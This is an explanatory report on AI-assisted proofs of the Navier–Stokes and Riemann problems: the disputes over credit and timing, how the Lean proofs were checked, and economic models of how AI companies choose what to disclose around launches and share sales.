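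Nobody disputes that a rumour about the pair's work prompted OpenAI's effort, but there is disagreement about what else OpenAI learned. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that the company had found out about the pair's progress and adopted their method. He thought a model given only the problem statement would be very unlikely to choose the forced route within days, since almost nobody else was working on it. He told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more than it admitted.

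The choice of route is weak evidence of a leak. Statements C and D explicitly mention the outside force, and OpenAI says it gave its agents every version of the problem. The agents also had a stored copy of the internet, where a system told to prove C could have found the method Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published. Bubeck said OpenAI solved Euler by completely different means from the pair's, although its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs.

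It is harder to establish whether OpenAI trained its models on the pair's drafts. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," Bubeck said, but this doesn't cover training. OpenAI says that no one looked up specific user data and that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was released. The company thinks it unlikely that its models improved by training on de-identified records of the pair's sessions, but says it can't exclude the possibility. The dates leave this possible, because training of the new model began six days after the pair had verified their Euler proof. Buckmaster said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. An outsider would need the company's training records to find out.

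Willison's less sinister reading is that OpenAI saw a chance to show off its latest model and gave little thought to how it would look to scoop its own paying users. This fits the facts that both sides accept, but it wouldn't excuse the offer to leave out Alpöge, if OpenAI made it.

### Checks on the proof

The Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said that OpenAI's Lean code compiled as expected, and he told NPR that mathematicians seemed to agree that the result was correct. As with any Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem.

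Mathematicians found the 166-page paper hard to read. Gómez-Serrano said it "is not written for humans" and complained that it didn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. He expected it to help the field only after "some serious re-writing". James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Buckmaster, who was not a neutral reviewer, called it "a terribly written paper" but said much the same of his own.

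The Lean code also gives less support to the written argument than readers might assume. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this by giving Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted that proof, although the original argument was still wrong.

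Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper bounds the size of a function and its derivatives using four more derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result is weaker because it requires five. The paper and the code also use different arguments to reach different bounds on a pressure term.

The three mathematicians acknowledge that none of this casts doubt on the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI's code evidently proves the theorem without the stronger bound. But a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

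They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text. This doesn't stop specialists from comparing this one paper with its code.

The Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't accept direct submissions, and its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* set three conditions before it will consider a solution. Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026) lists these as publication in a recognised outlet, at least two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians. The Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 9 September, and under these rules it couldn't consider OpenAI's proof before September 2028. The use of a force doesn't disqualify the proof by itself, because statements C and D of the official problem description include one, and the Institute applies its standard evaluation to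 a Navier–Stokes solution in either direction. The Institute alone decides whether a solution answers the official questions satisfactorily.

### A claim without an outside force

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. If the proof is correct, it answers the question OpenAI's proof left open. Alpöge published a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

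Tao (2026) explains the strategy, for which the pair again relied heavily on AI, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales. The pair then prove that an exact solution exists close to it. This is one of the routes specialists had expected to work, and it is closer to the computer-based tradition than to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers.

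This kind of argument works only if the approximation is accurate enough, so readers must be able to check the numbers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the pair had not released the key numerical calculation behind their 79-page paper. Tao mentions a Lean version of the proof. Both accounts could be correct if the published code relies on numbers that the pair have not yet released. Tao also thinks the paper needs more work before it is a proper, professionally written proof, although readers can already see the general strategy.

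The pair had more success with the Euler equations. With Matei Coiculescu, they released a readable proof of the unforced case and a Lean version. OpenAI had announced a proof of unforced Euler in September, so the theorem was not new. Tao considered this the result that mathematicians had digested best of the three from November.

### The 722 papers

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, many with Lean versions. It warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors. The papers came from about 4,000 attempted problems, a success rate of roughly 18% if each paper settles one problem and is correct.

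The figure of 4,000 is the number of problems attempted, which Tao had found missing from announcements of this kind. At a success rate of 18%, the system fails on most problems, but one that can settle even one open problem in six would still be extraordinary.

How far the 18% applies to other problems depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000. If its staff picked problems that looked solvable, the rate on typical open problems would be lower. The number of attempts and the cost per problem also matter, as Epoch AI's tests of Astra on the Erdős problems showed.

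OpenAI had also given partial figures for what the September run attempted. The run produced a proof for one of the six open Millennium problems, and about 170 billion of its 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The other five Millennium problems were not a fair test of the model, because the researchers moved agents off them partway through.

A count of failures doesn't show which approaches the model tried. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports Tao's complaint that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches, which often lead to later discoveries. He had hoped that AI would serve mathematicians as a microscope serves biologists. He worried that companies were instead using it to produce answers without the insight behind them, and that mathematicians would become less willing to share unfinished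 work.

### The Fields medallists and OpenAI's advisory group

On 10 September, the European Mathematical Society called the result a milestone, while raising questions about credit, authorship and access to research tools. The next day, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the episode could have shown the power of collaboration between people and AI but had become a "scrappy, messy battle" because of human decisions.

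OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up what it called an independent mathematics advisory group, to help it review new results and share them with mathematicians. Its members include Martin Hairer of EPFL, a university in Lausanne, who had signed the medallists' statement. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on "how to pace our internal progress on mathematics".

This limit matters because much of the damage in September came from OpenAI's decision to start work on the problem. OpenAI put thousands of agents on it after hearing that other people might have solved it, and Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed out their papers in response. A group that sees only finished results could ask for a clearer paper or fairer credit, but only after the competing teams had done the work.

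## The Riemann hypothesis proof found with Claude

Ten weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified the proof within a day, although nobody had read all of it. Little is public about how much work the model needed to find it.

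### What the hypothesis says

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …, which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers *s*. A complex number has two parts, like map coordinates, and the first is called its real part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2, which would put them on a vertical line called the critical line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, which is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error for the numbers up to *x* is below √*x* × ln *x* / (8π) once *x* passes a few thousand.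 That limit is about 1.1 million when *x* is a trillion, and it would also hold for numbers too large to check by counting. Computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but there are infinitely many.

### The August result

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Jarred Sumner, who had supervised the port of Bun and is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. The model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When he told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed each other's arguments. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

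Claude made its advance by combining existing research. A set of techniques from 1973 had relied on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, but several mathematicians had recently found ways to use them without it. Claude combined this work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked the paper. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined it at short notice. Goldston had co-written some of the research Claude used. Another Anthropic employee and Claude produced a Lean version, which passed the comparator.

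Anthropic said it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. James Maynard agreed in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that there was "no pathway" from such techniques to the hypothesis. Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not prove it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would not change the percentage. Maynard also praised the announcement as "remarkably restrained" and said it properly credited earlier work. The proof that followed three months later used a different method.

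### A four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean

On 20 November Alpöge, who was already known for his part in the Navier–Stokes dispute, posted a four-page note on his personal website. According to Hindustan Times, he didn't announce it on social media. He wrote that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that the same method proved a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. He released no readable paper. The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

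IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. The outlet's earlier article, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that the announcement did not specify the version.

Alpöge said that a written version would be unreadable, and added in a footnote that he had tried to produce one and "hit 250,000+ pages". Many news outlets repeated the number. On 23 November he said the number had been a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The joke does not affect the Lean code. In December, The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages.

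### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the note at length. According to the note, Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Near the end, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

The starting point was a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a branch of mathematics where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a triple zero at every point, there can be at most four points. Mathematicians detect these repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

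Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested about √*X* lifts.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes its central idea as a conflict between divisibility and size. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2^10, for example, must be at least 1,024. The proof builds more complicated objects that become more divisible the further the count of primes is from its expected value, then shows that these objects are too small for the difference to be large. Each extra lift strengthens the conflict by the same amount, but the losses elsewhere in the argument grow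 with the square of the number of lifts. A chain of about √*X* lifts gives the best balance, which produces the 1/2 in Riemann's hypothesis.

Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered all of this mathematics. He warned that his description of the parts Claude had worked out came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also published a timeline covering about six weeks of work, from 6 October to 16 November. The last entry is "GRH", for the generalized hypothesis.

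### The certification of 21 November

Two organisations jointly certified the proof the next day. The Lean Focused Research Organization is a nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative supports Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their verdict that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Volunteers had spent the day checking the files, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a detailed log of his own tests. The main checks covered different ways in which the proof could have failed:

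| Check | Problem it would reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Broken or missing steps | No errors |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A proof of some other claim | Two independent tools found a match |
| List the axioms | A hidden assumption, such as the hypothesis itself | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Run other proof checkers | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Every completed check accepted the proof |

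According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, dozens of people compiled the library separately and obtained the same proof file. The checkers then worked on this exported file instead of the original code, which could have contained instructions designed to interfere with them.

Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis came from an earlier project, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described more than a year before Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge and Claude therefore had to prove a statement that other people had already written. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which gives some further protection against a mistake in the wording.

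The independent checkers were surprisingly fast. The checker nanoda took about 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. A third, lean4lean, stopped at its step limit on five of the files but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Separate teams wrote the checkers in several programming languages, so the same bug is unlikely to affect them all. According to the joint statement, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

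*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Sutherland was still rerunning the exported proof through Lean's standard kernel. According to the joint statement, its own volunteers also used that kernel to check the proof, so his unfinished run left no obvious gap in the certification.

### How far the checks extend

The two organisations certified the classical Riemann hypothesis, which concerns only the zeta function. The generalized hypothesis is the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related functions that describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Many published theorems depend on this broader version.

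The generalized result has also passed strong tests, although the certificate doesn't name it. Alpöge's library has five main theorems, including those for every Dirichlet L-function, and *Гипотеза Римана* reports that two comparison tools matched all five to their intended statements. Other families of functions would need a further proof. Alpöge wrote only that he expected to reach the broader "extended" hypothesis with more time.

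On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to some of these other functions. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three outside theorems. Root.cz reported on 1 December that someone still had to confirm that the code states those theorems correctly.

### Shorter proofs and readable explanations

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, which Claude also wrote in Lean. One has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations for readers, and the other has about 76,000. Rubinstein finished checking the 76,000-line version the next day and found no errors.

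ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that outsiders had found the final argument directly used only 6.6% of the original code. Most of the rest built the mathematics that the argument needed. Deleting everything that the main theorems didn't use removed only about 8%, and that smaller version never compiled. Sernau said he couldn't reveal much about his method. He had expanded the definitions into one long proof, looked for simplifications and repackaged it, and he had replaced some parts with entirely new arguments. The compact version compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer, compared with 21 hours for the original on a powerful rented one.

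A shorter program is still hard for a mathematician to learn from. Rubinstein has written a longer guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, but its 265-page draft of 22 November lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, are attempts to turn the whole proof into ordinary mathematics. AI wrote much of both, and by 1 December nobody had completed an independent human review.

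Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, is comfortable relying on Lean because it is "way pickier than I am". Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI and that no person fully understood it. Eugenia Cheng went further and compared the proof to flying up Everest in a helicopter, a feat of engineering that has nothing to do with mountaineering. These objections concern the proof's value to mathematicians, not its correctness.

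The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historically significant but told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". No journal had published a full account by early December 2026, so under its two-year rule the institute cannot decide before December 2028.

### The timing of the share sale

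Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on Wednesday 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50 and traded at about $107 at midday. Alpöge posted his note on Friday.

He called the timing "horrible". By his account, the proof came together late on Sunday 15 November. He messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with a question that began "Hypothetically, if I were to have", and eventually asked whether he could announce a result. He wrote that "there was a constraint to respect" and that the company's leadership shared his view of how to proceed. He took responsibility for being unwilling to wait any longer. He added that there was "an obvious cynical view, to do with the timing", "but it is false".

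Alpöge did not say what the constraint was. Mint, citing the Associated Press, connects his question to Amodei with Anthropic's coming stock market debut. Companies selling shares face legal limits on what they can say, which may explain the constraint. Anthropic hasn't given its own account. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that it did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment, and TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* reports that it declined to comment. Alpöge's question shows that the company's leaders knew of the announcement beforehand, but it isn't clear whether they chose the date.

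Investors had already paid $83 a share when Alpöge published, which is evidence against the cynical view that Anthropic used the proof to raise more money from the sale. But good news could have helped anyone who held the shares afterwards, and investors who bought on Wednesday or Thursday did not know about a result that Alpöge had begun to raise with Amodei days earlier.

Freedom Bunker reported that the share price was falling towards $83 on Friday morning. It gave no cause and didn't say whether the fall began before or after the note appeared. Newly listed shares often move sharply for many reasons, so the price can't show how investors judged the proof.

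### What the proof reveals about the model

The checks are good evidence that an internal version of Claude can contribute original ideas to very difficult mathematics when it works with a specialist. Conrey, who studies the hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think "any human was about to find this". Mathematicians can check the proof without trusting Anthropic, but the division of credit relies on Alpöge's account. He had an interest in making his employer's model look good, but also a personal reason to claim more credit for himself.

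The proof is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone because a number theorist who had been planning for the problem since his student days guided it in the autumn. In August, Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis with encouragement from a programmer who had no mathematical training. The model may also have improved between the two attempts, and nobody has published a test that would separate the effect of any improvement from that of the number theorist's guidance.

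The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, argues that this result should worry people more than earlier ones because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. With the earlier results, a sceptic could suspect that AI had solved whichever famous problems turned out to be easy for it. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic picked an easy target afterwards, but it doesn't show how many attempts the company made on this problem or on others. The 650 failed ideas from August are on record, while there is no similar figure for the autumn.

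Anthropic has also not published the computing cost, though it disclosed more about two earlier projects. The August result took 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $3,900 at Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million, not counting input. In the other project, Claude wrote a Lean version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reported that this took 11 days and about six billion output tokens for 13 million lines, and that some early attempts failed. At the same number of tokens per line, the Riemann code would have needed about eight billion output tokens, or roughly $1 million at the Mythos Preview price. This estimate is rough because Claude had an existing proof of Fermat's theorem to follow but had to help find one for the Riemann hypothesis.

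Anyone with a suitable computer can recheck the proof, but outsiders can't rerun the search that found it, because they have neither the internal model nor a full record of its sessions with Alpöge. The closest thing to an outside repetition is a claim about shortening the proof. A commenter called jychang, whom ITHome quotes, claimed to have completed about 70% of a compact version with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription before Anthropic published its own. Even if the claim is accurate, jychang started from a finished proof.

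## How competition shapes what is published and when

The developers in these cases decided which results to publish, when, and how much to reveal about their methods. Economists have studied decisions like these since the early 1980s, mostly those made by sellers of goods or shares. Their models show how a company can hide a poor result without lying, even from readers who know that companies do this.

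### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can keep quiet but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples after the sale. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers can then assume that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak, and so on down to the empty box. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly concludes that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

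Grossman's argument holds only if buyers can verify the claim and know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers still withhold information that rivals couldn't use against them. One explanation, as summarised in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), is that a company can't prove it has no evidence, so a company with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

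Suppose the quality of firms is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half the firms hold a test result that proves their quality, and the other half have none. Investors value a firm at its proven quality if it publishes its result, and at the average quality of all silent firms if it publishes nothing.

If every firm kept quiet, investors would value each at 0.5, so firms with results above 0.5 would publish. The silent firms would then be those without a result, which average 0.5, and half as many with results below 0.5, which average 0.25, for an overall average of 0.417. Firms between 0.417 and 0.5 would now gain by publishing, and the average would fall again, to 0.414. The process stops there (at exactly √2 − 1) because a firm of that quality gets the same price whether it publishes or not.

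Out of 100 firms, about 29 publish a result, 21 hide one and 50 have none to publish. The investors in this example make no mistake on average, but someone who looked only at the published results would see an average quality of 0.71, when the true average is 0.5.

The cutoff depends on how many firms hold a result. If a share *q* of firms has none, firms below √*q* / (1 + √*q*) stay silent:

| Share of firms with a result | Firms with results below this stay silent |
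|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 (every firm publishes) |

Customers can be almost certain that a frontier developer has run the best-known coding benchmark on its new model, so leaving that score out of a launch announcement looks bad. They can't tell which of several hundred lesser-known tests the developer has also run, so it can omit a poor result on one of those with little harm to its reputation. They also can't tell how many versions of a model it tried, as with Meta's 27 private entries on Chatbot Arena.

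The example simplifies the real situation. A developer that expects to do badly on a test can avoid running it, and then it has no result to hide. Outsiders often can't verify a score from an internal model, so Grossman's other condition isn't met. Readers may also be less suspicious than the investors in the example. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, a laboratory experiment published by Jin, Luca and Martin in 2021, senders withheld the less favourable results, and many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

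Publishing can also help rivals, and economists call the resulting harm to the publisher a proprietary cost. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that combines this cost with Dye's uncertainty. In the example above, a cost of 0.1 for publishing raises the cutoff from 0.41 to 0.52, so results slightly above average also stay hidden. This cost may be the more important reason for secrecy about training methods, which give competitors much more to copy than a benchmark score alone.

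### Launches on the same day

Competing AI developers have announced models on the same day several times. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023. Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024, the day OpenAI showed its video model, Sora. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all announced new models on 5 August 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026.

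Some announcements would fall on the same day by chance. If two companies each made 12 notable announcements a year on random working days, they would have about a 44% chance of sharing at least one date. Four companies form six pairs, which together would average three or four shared dates a year. Companies also tend to avoid Fridays and holidays, which makes coincidences more likely. A list of shared dates is therefore weak evidence that any company was reacting to a rival.

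A company responding to a rival's announcement the same day can only bring forward or hold back the announcement of a model that is nearly ready, because it has no time to build a new one. If that happened in February, the competition affected who got attention that day, and perhaps how much time staff had for final checks, but not what the models could do.

One firm's disclosure can lead others to disclose too. After Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries, other banks made similar announcements (Dye and Sridharan, 1995, *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*). Dye and Sridharan interpret such disclosures as attempts to influence how the financial market values a firm. The table above shows one way a disclosure could prompt others. When a rival publishes a score on a new test, outsiders become more confident that every firm has run it, and the firms that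 say nothing look worse.

People who explained their own decisions provide the clearest evidence on timing. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge rushed out their papers because OpenAI had learned of their progress. In the Olympiad case, by contrast, the idea that OpenAI wanted to announce before Google is an inference from the dates.

### What developers leave out

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's scores on many exams but omitted its size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI gave "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

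The evidence about Google DeepMind is less direct. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and made it harder to get research approved. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini unfavorably with GPT-4. These accounts come from unnamed staff and could be incomplete, but they describe two kinds of secrecy. Delaying a paper on a new method avoids a proprietary cost, which is the advantage that publication would give rivals. Blocking an unflattering comparison protects the company's reputation, and, as in Dye's model, outsiders wouldn't know the comparison existed.

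The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Its 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies they hadn't scored before, so the drop doesn't mean every company became more secretive. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources and the effects of their models after release.

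The index doesn't record why a company left something out, but it suggests that the large frontier developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score and gain little from a high one. This would explain why their scores cluster in the middle, though the scores alone can't confirm it. IBM's result shows that a company can publish much more and stay in business, but IBM may have less to lose by describing its methods, because it sells mainly to other companies and its models don't compete for the top of the rankings.

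### Early previews and expensive showcases

OpenAI previewed o3 almost four months before the public release. The lead on Epoch AI's index typically lasts about seven weeks, so a company that waits months to announce the finished product risks doing so after a rival has moved ahead. A preview lets the company claim the record early, and customers may delay signing with someone else.

This motive is an inference. OpenAI also invited safety researchers to apply for early access to o3 when it announced the preview, which required making the model's existence public. It could have invited them without publishing a record score, however. Bertomeu and colleagues say disclosure may also benefit a company by signaling a strong advantage and deterring competitors. It could also encourage competitors to work harder.

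Developers have also spent a great deal on single demonstrations. o3's larger run on ARC-AGI cost about $456,000 in total by ARC Prize's current estimate, and the Navier–Stokes proof cost millions. But these sums are small for companies of this size. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Even $10 million would be less than 0.15% of that.

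Such spending isn't necessarily advertising. The C compiler was also a test of what Anthropic's models could do, and the company uses the translated version of Bun in its own product. OpenAI's choice of Navier–Stokes is better evidence of competition, because a rumour about other people's success prompted it. But OpenAI's researchers didn't expect to succeed, so they could also have been curious about their new model.

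### What changes when a developer sells shares

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with an investor considering a new share offering, where the company gives "an impressive demonstration of its new technology". Anthropic was in the company's position in 2026, and US securities law affected what it could say.

A company can't offer shares to the public until it files to sell them, and regulators can treat publicity that stirs up investors' interest as an offer. One exception, Rule 135, allows a short notice that an offering is coming. Anthropic (2026) published such a notice on 1 June and said it hadn't yet set the price or number of shares. Another exception lets a company keep publishing the kind of factual information it already gives customers. A model launch with benchmark scores can qualify, but the line between informing customers and exciting investors isn't sharp.

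Companies may also talk privately to large investors. Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues report in *Growth-slowdown dynamics* that Anthropic hosted about 100 venture capital investors in September to discuss its technology. In some of its meetings with potential investors, it stressed its biology research and the hope of curing diseases. It also played down competition from open-weight models, saying that few businesses relied on them. These details came from unnamed people familiar with the meetings.

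Anthropic was more cautious in the prospectus it made public in October, where it warned that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The private pitch and the public warning are compatible. At Vercel, a company that routes customers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, but Anthropic received almost two-thirds of the spending. A company can choose which of those facts to emphasise in a meeting, but it has a strong legal reason to include the unfavourable one in a prospectus.

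Companies face stricter liability for what they say in a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. If it includes a materially false claim or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from misleading, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Claims made elsewhere, such as in a blog post or an interview, fall under Rule 10b-5, a general fraud rule that requires investors to show intent or recklessness. This rule also applies to companies that haven't listed their shares.

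In 2024 the US Supreme Court decided, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that silence alone doesn't violate the part of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A developer that never mentions a failed benchmark would usually be safe. One that tells investors its model "solves 80% of tasks" without adding that it needed four attempts at each could violate the rule, if the difference mattered to investors. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't.

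The law therefore discourages exaggeration more than selective disclosure. It also encourages companies to list everything that could go wrong, since a disclosed risk is harder to sue over. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the whole filing is 335 pages long and quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, saying that long lists of risks are common.

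Some of Anthropic's warnings concern its tests of its own models. The company makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company can't guarantee it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict. Anthropic also warns that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. These admissions are useful, even if lawyers helped write them, because a system card can give readers the impression that the developer has measured everything important.

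The prospectus also shows why Anthropic needs to keep announcing new models. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Some of this must have come from existing customers moving to the newest version, so not all of it depended on novelty. But prices fall quickly for models that no longer stand out. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at the same level of performance fell 97% from the end of 2024. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic is saying that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors, and that it won't slow down alone.

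A stock market listing also makes unreleased results more sensitive inside the company, because an employee who knows about one could use it to trade shares. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that, after two early opportunities to sell, most staff must set the number of shares, price and date of any later sale in advance. For many of them, Anthropic requires at least 60 days between making the plan and the first sale, twice the legal minimum of 30. One aim of these rules is to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly. The rules can't settle questions about when the company publishes. Such questions followed the Riemann announcement, and Alpöge denied that its timing was deliberate.

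Google and Meta were already publicly traded. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to go public, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so for now it doesn't have to publish a prospectus or quarterly accounts.

### Results published against a company's interest

Developers publish favourable results, but also a good deal that seems to hurt them. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had failed on a simulated industrial network. Carlini listed his compiler's faults before anyone else had found them, and OpenAI disclosed how often its staff had stepped in during First Proof.

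Ordinary companies also publish bad news about themselves. Bertomeu and colleagues found that many of the earnings forecasts managers chose to publish were worse than expected. The simplest models can't explain these forecasts, because they predict that a manager with bad news will keep quiet. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the cost of publishing varies between firms in ways outsiders can't see. For some firms the cost is negative, because silence would bring a penalty such as a lawsuit.

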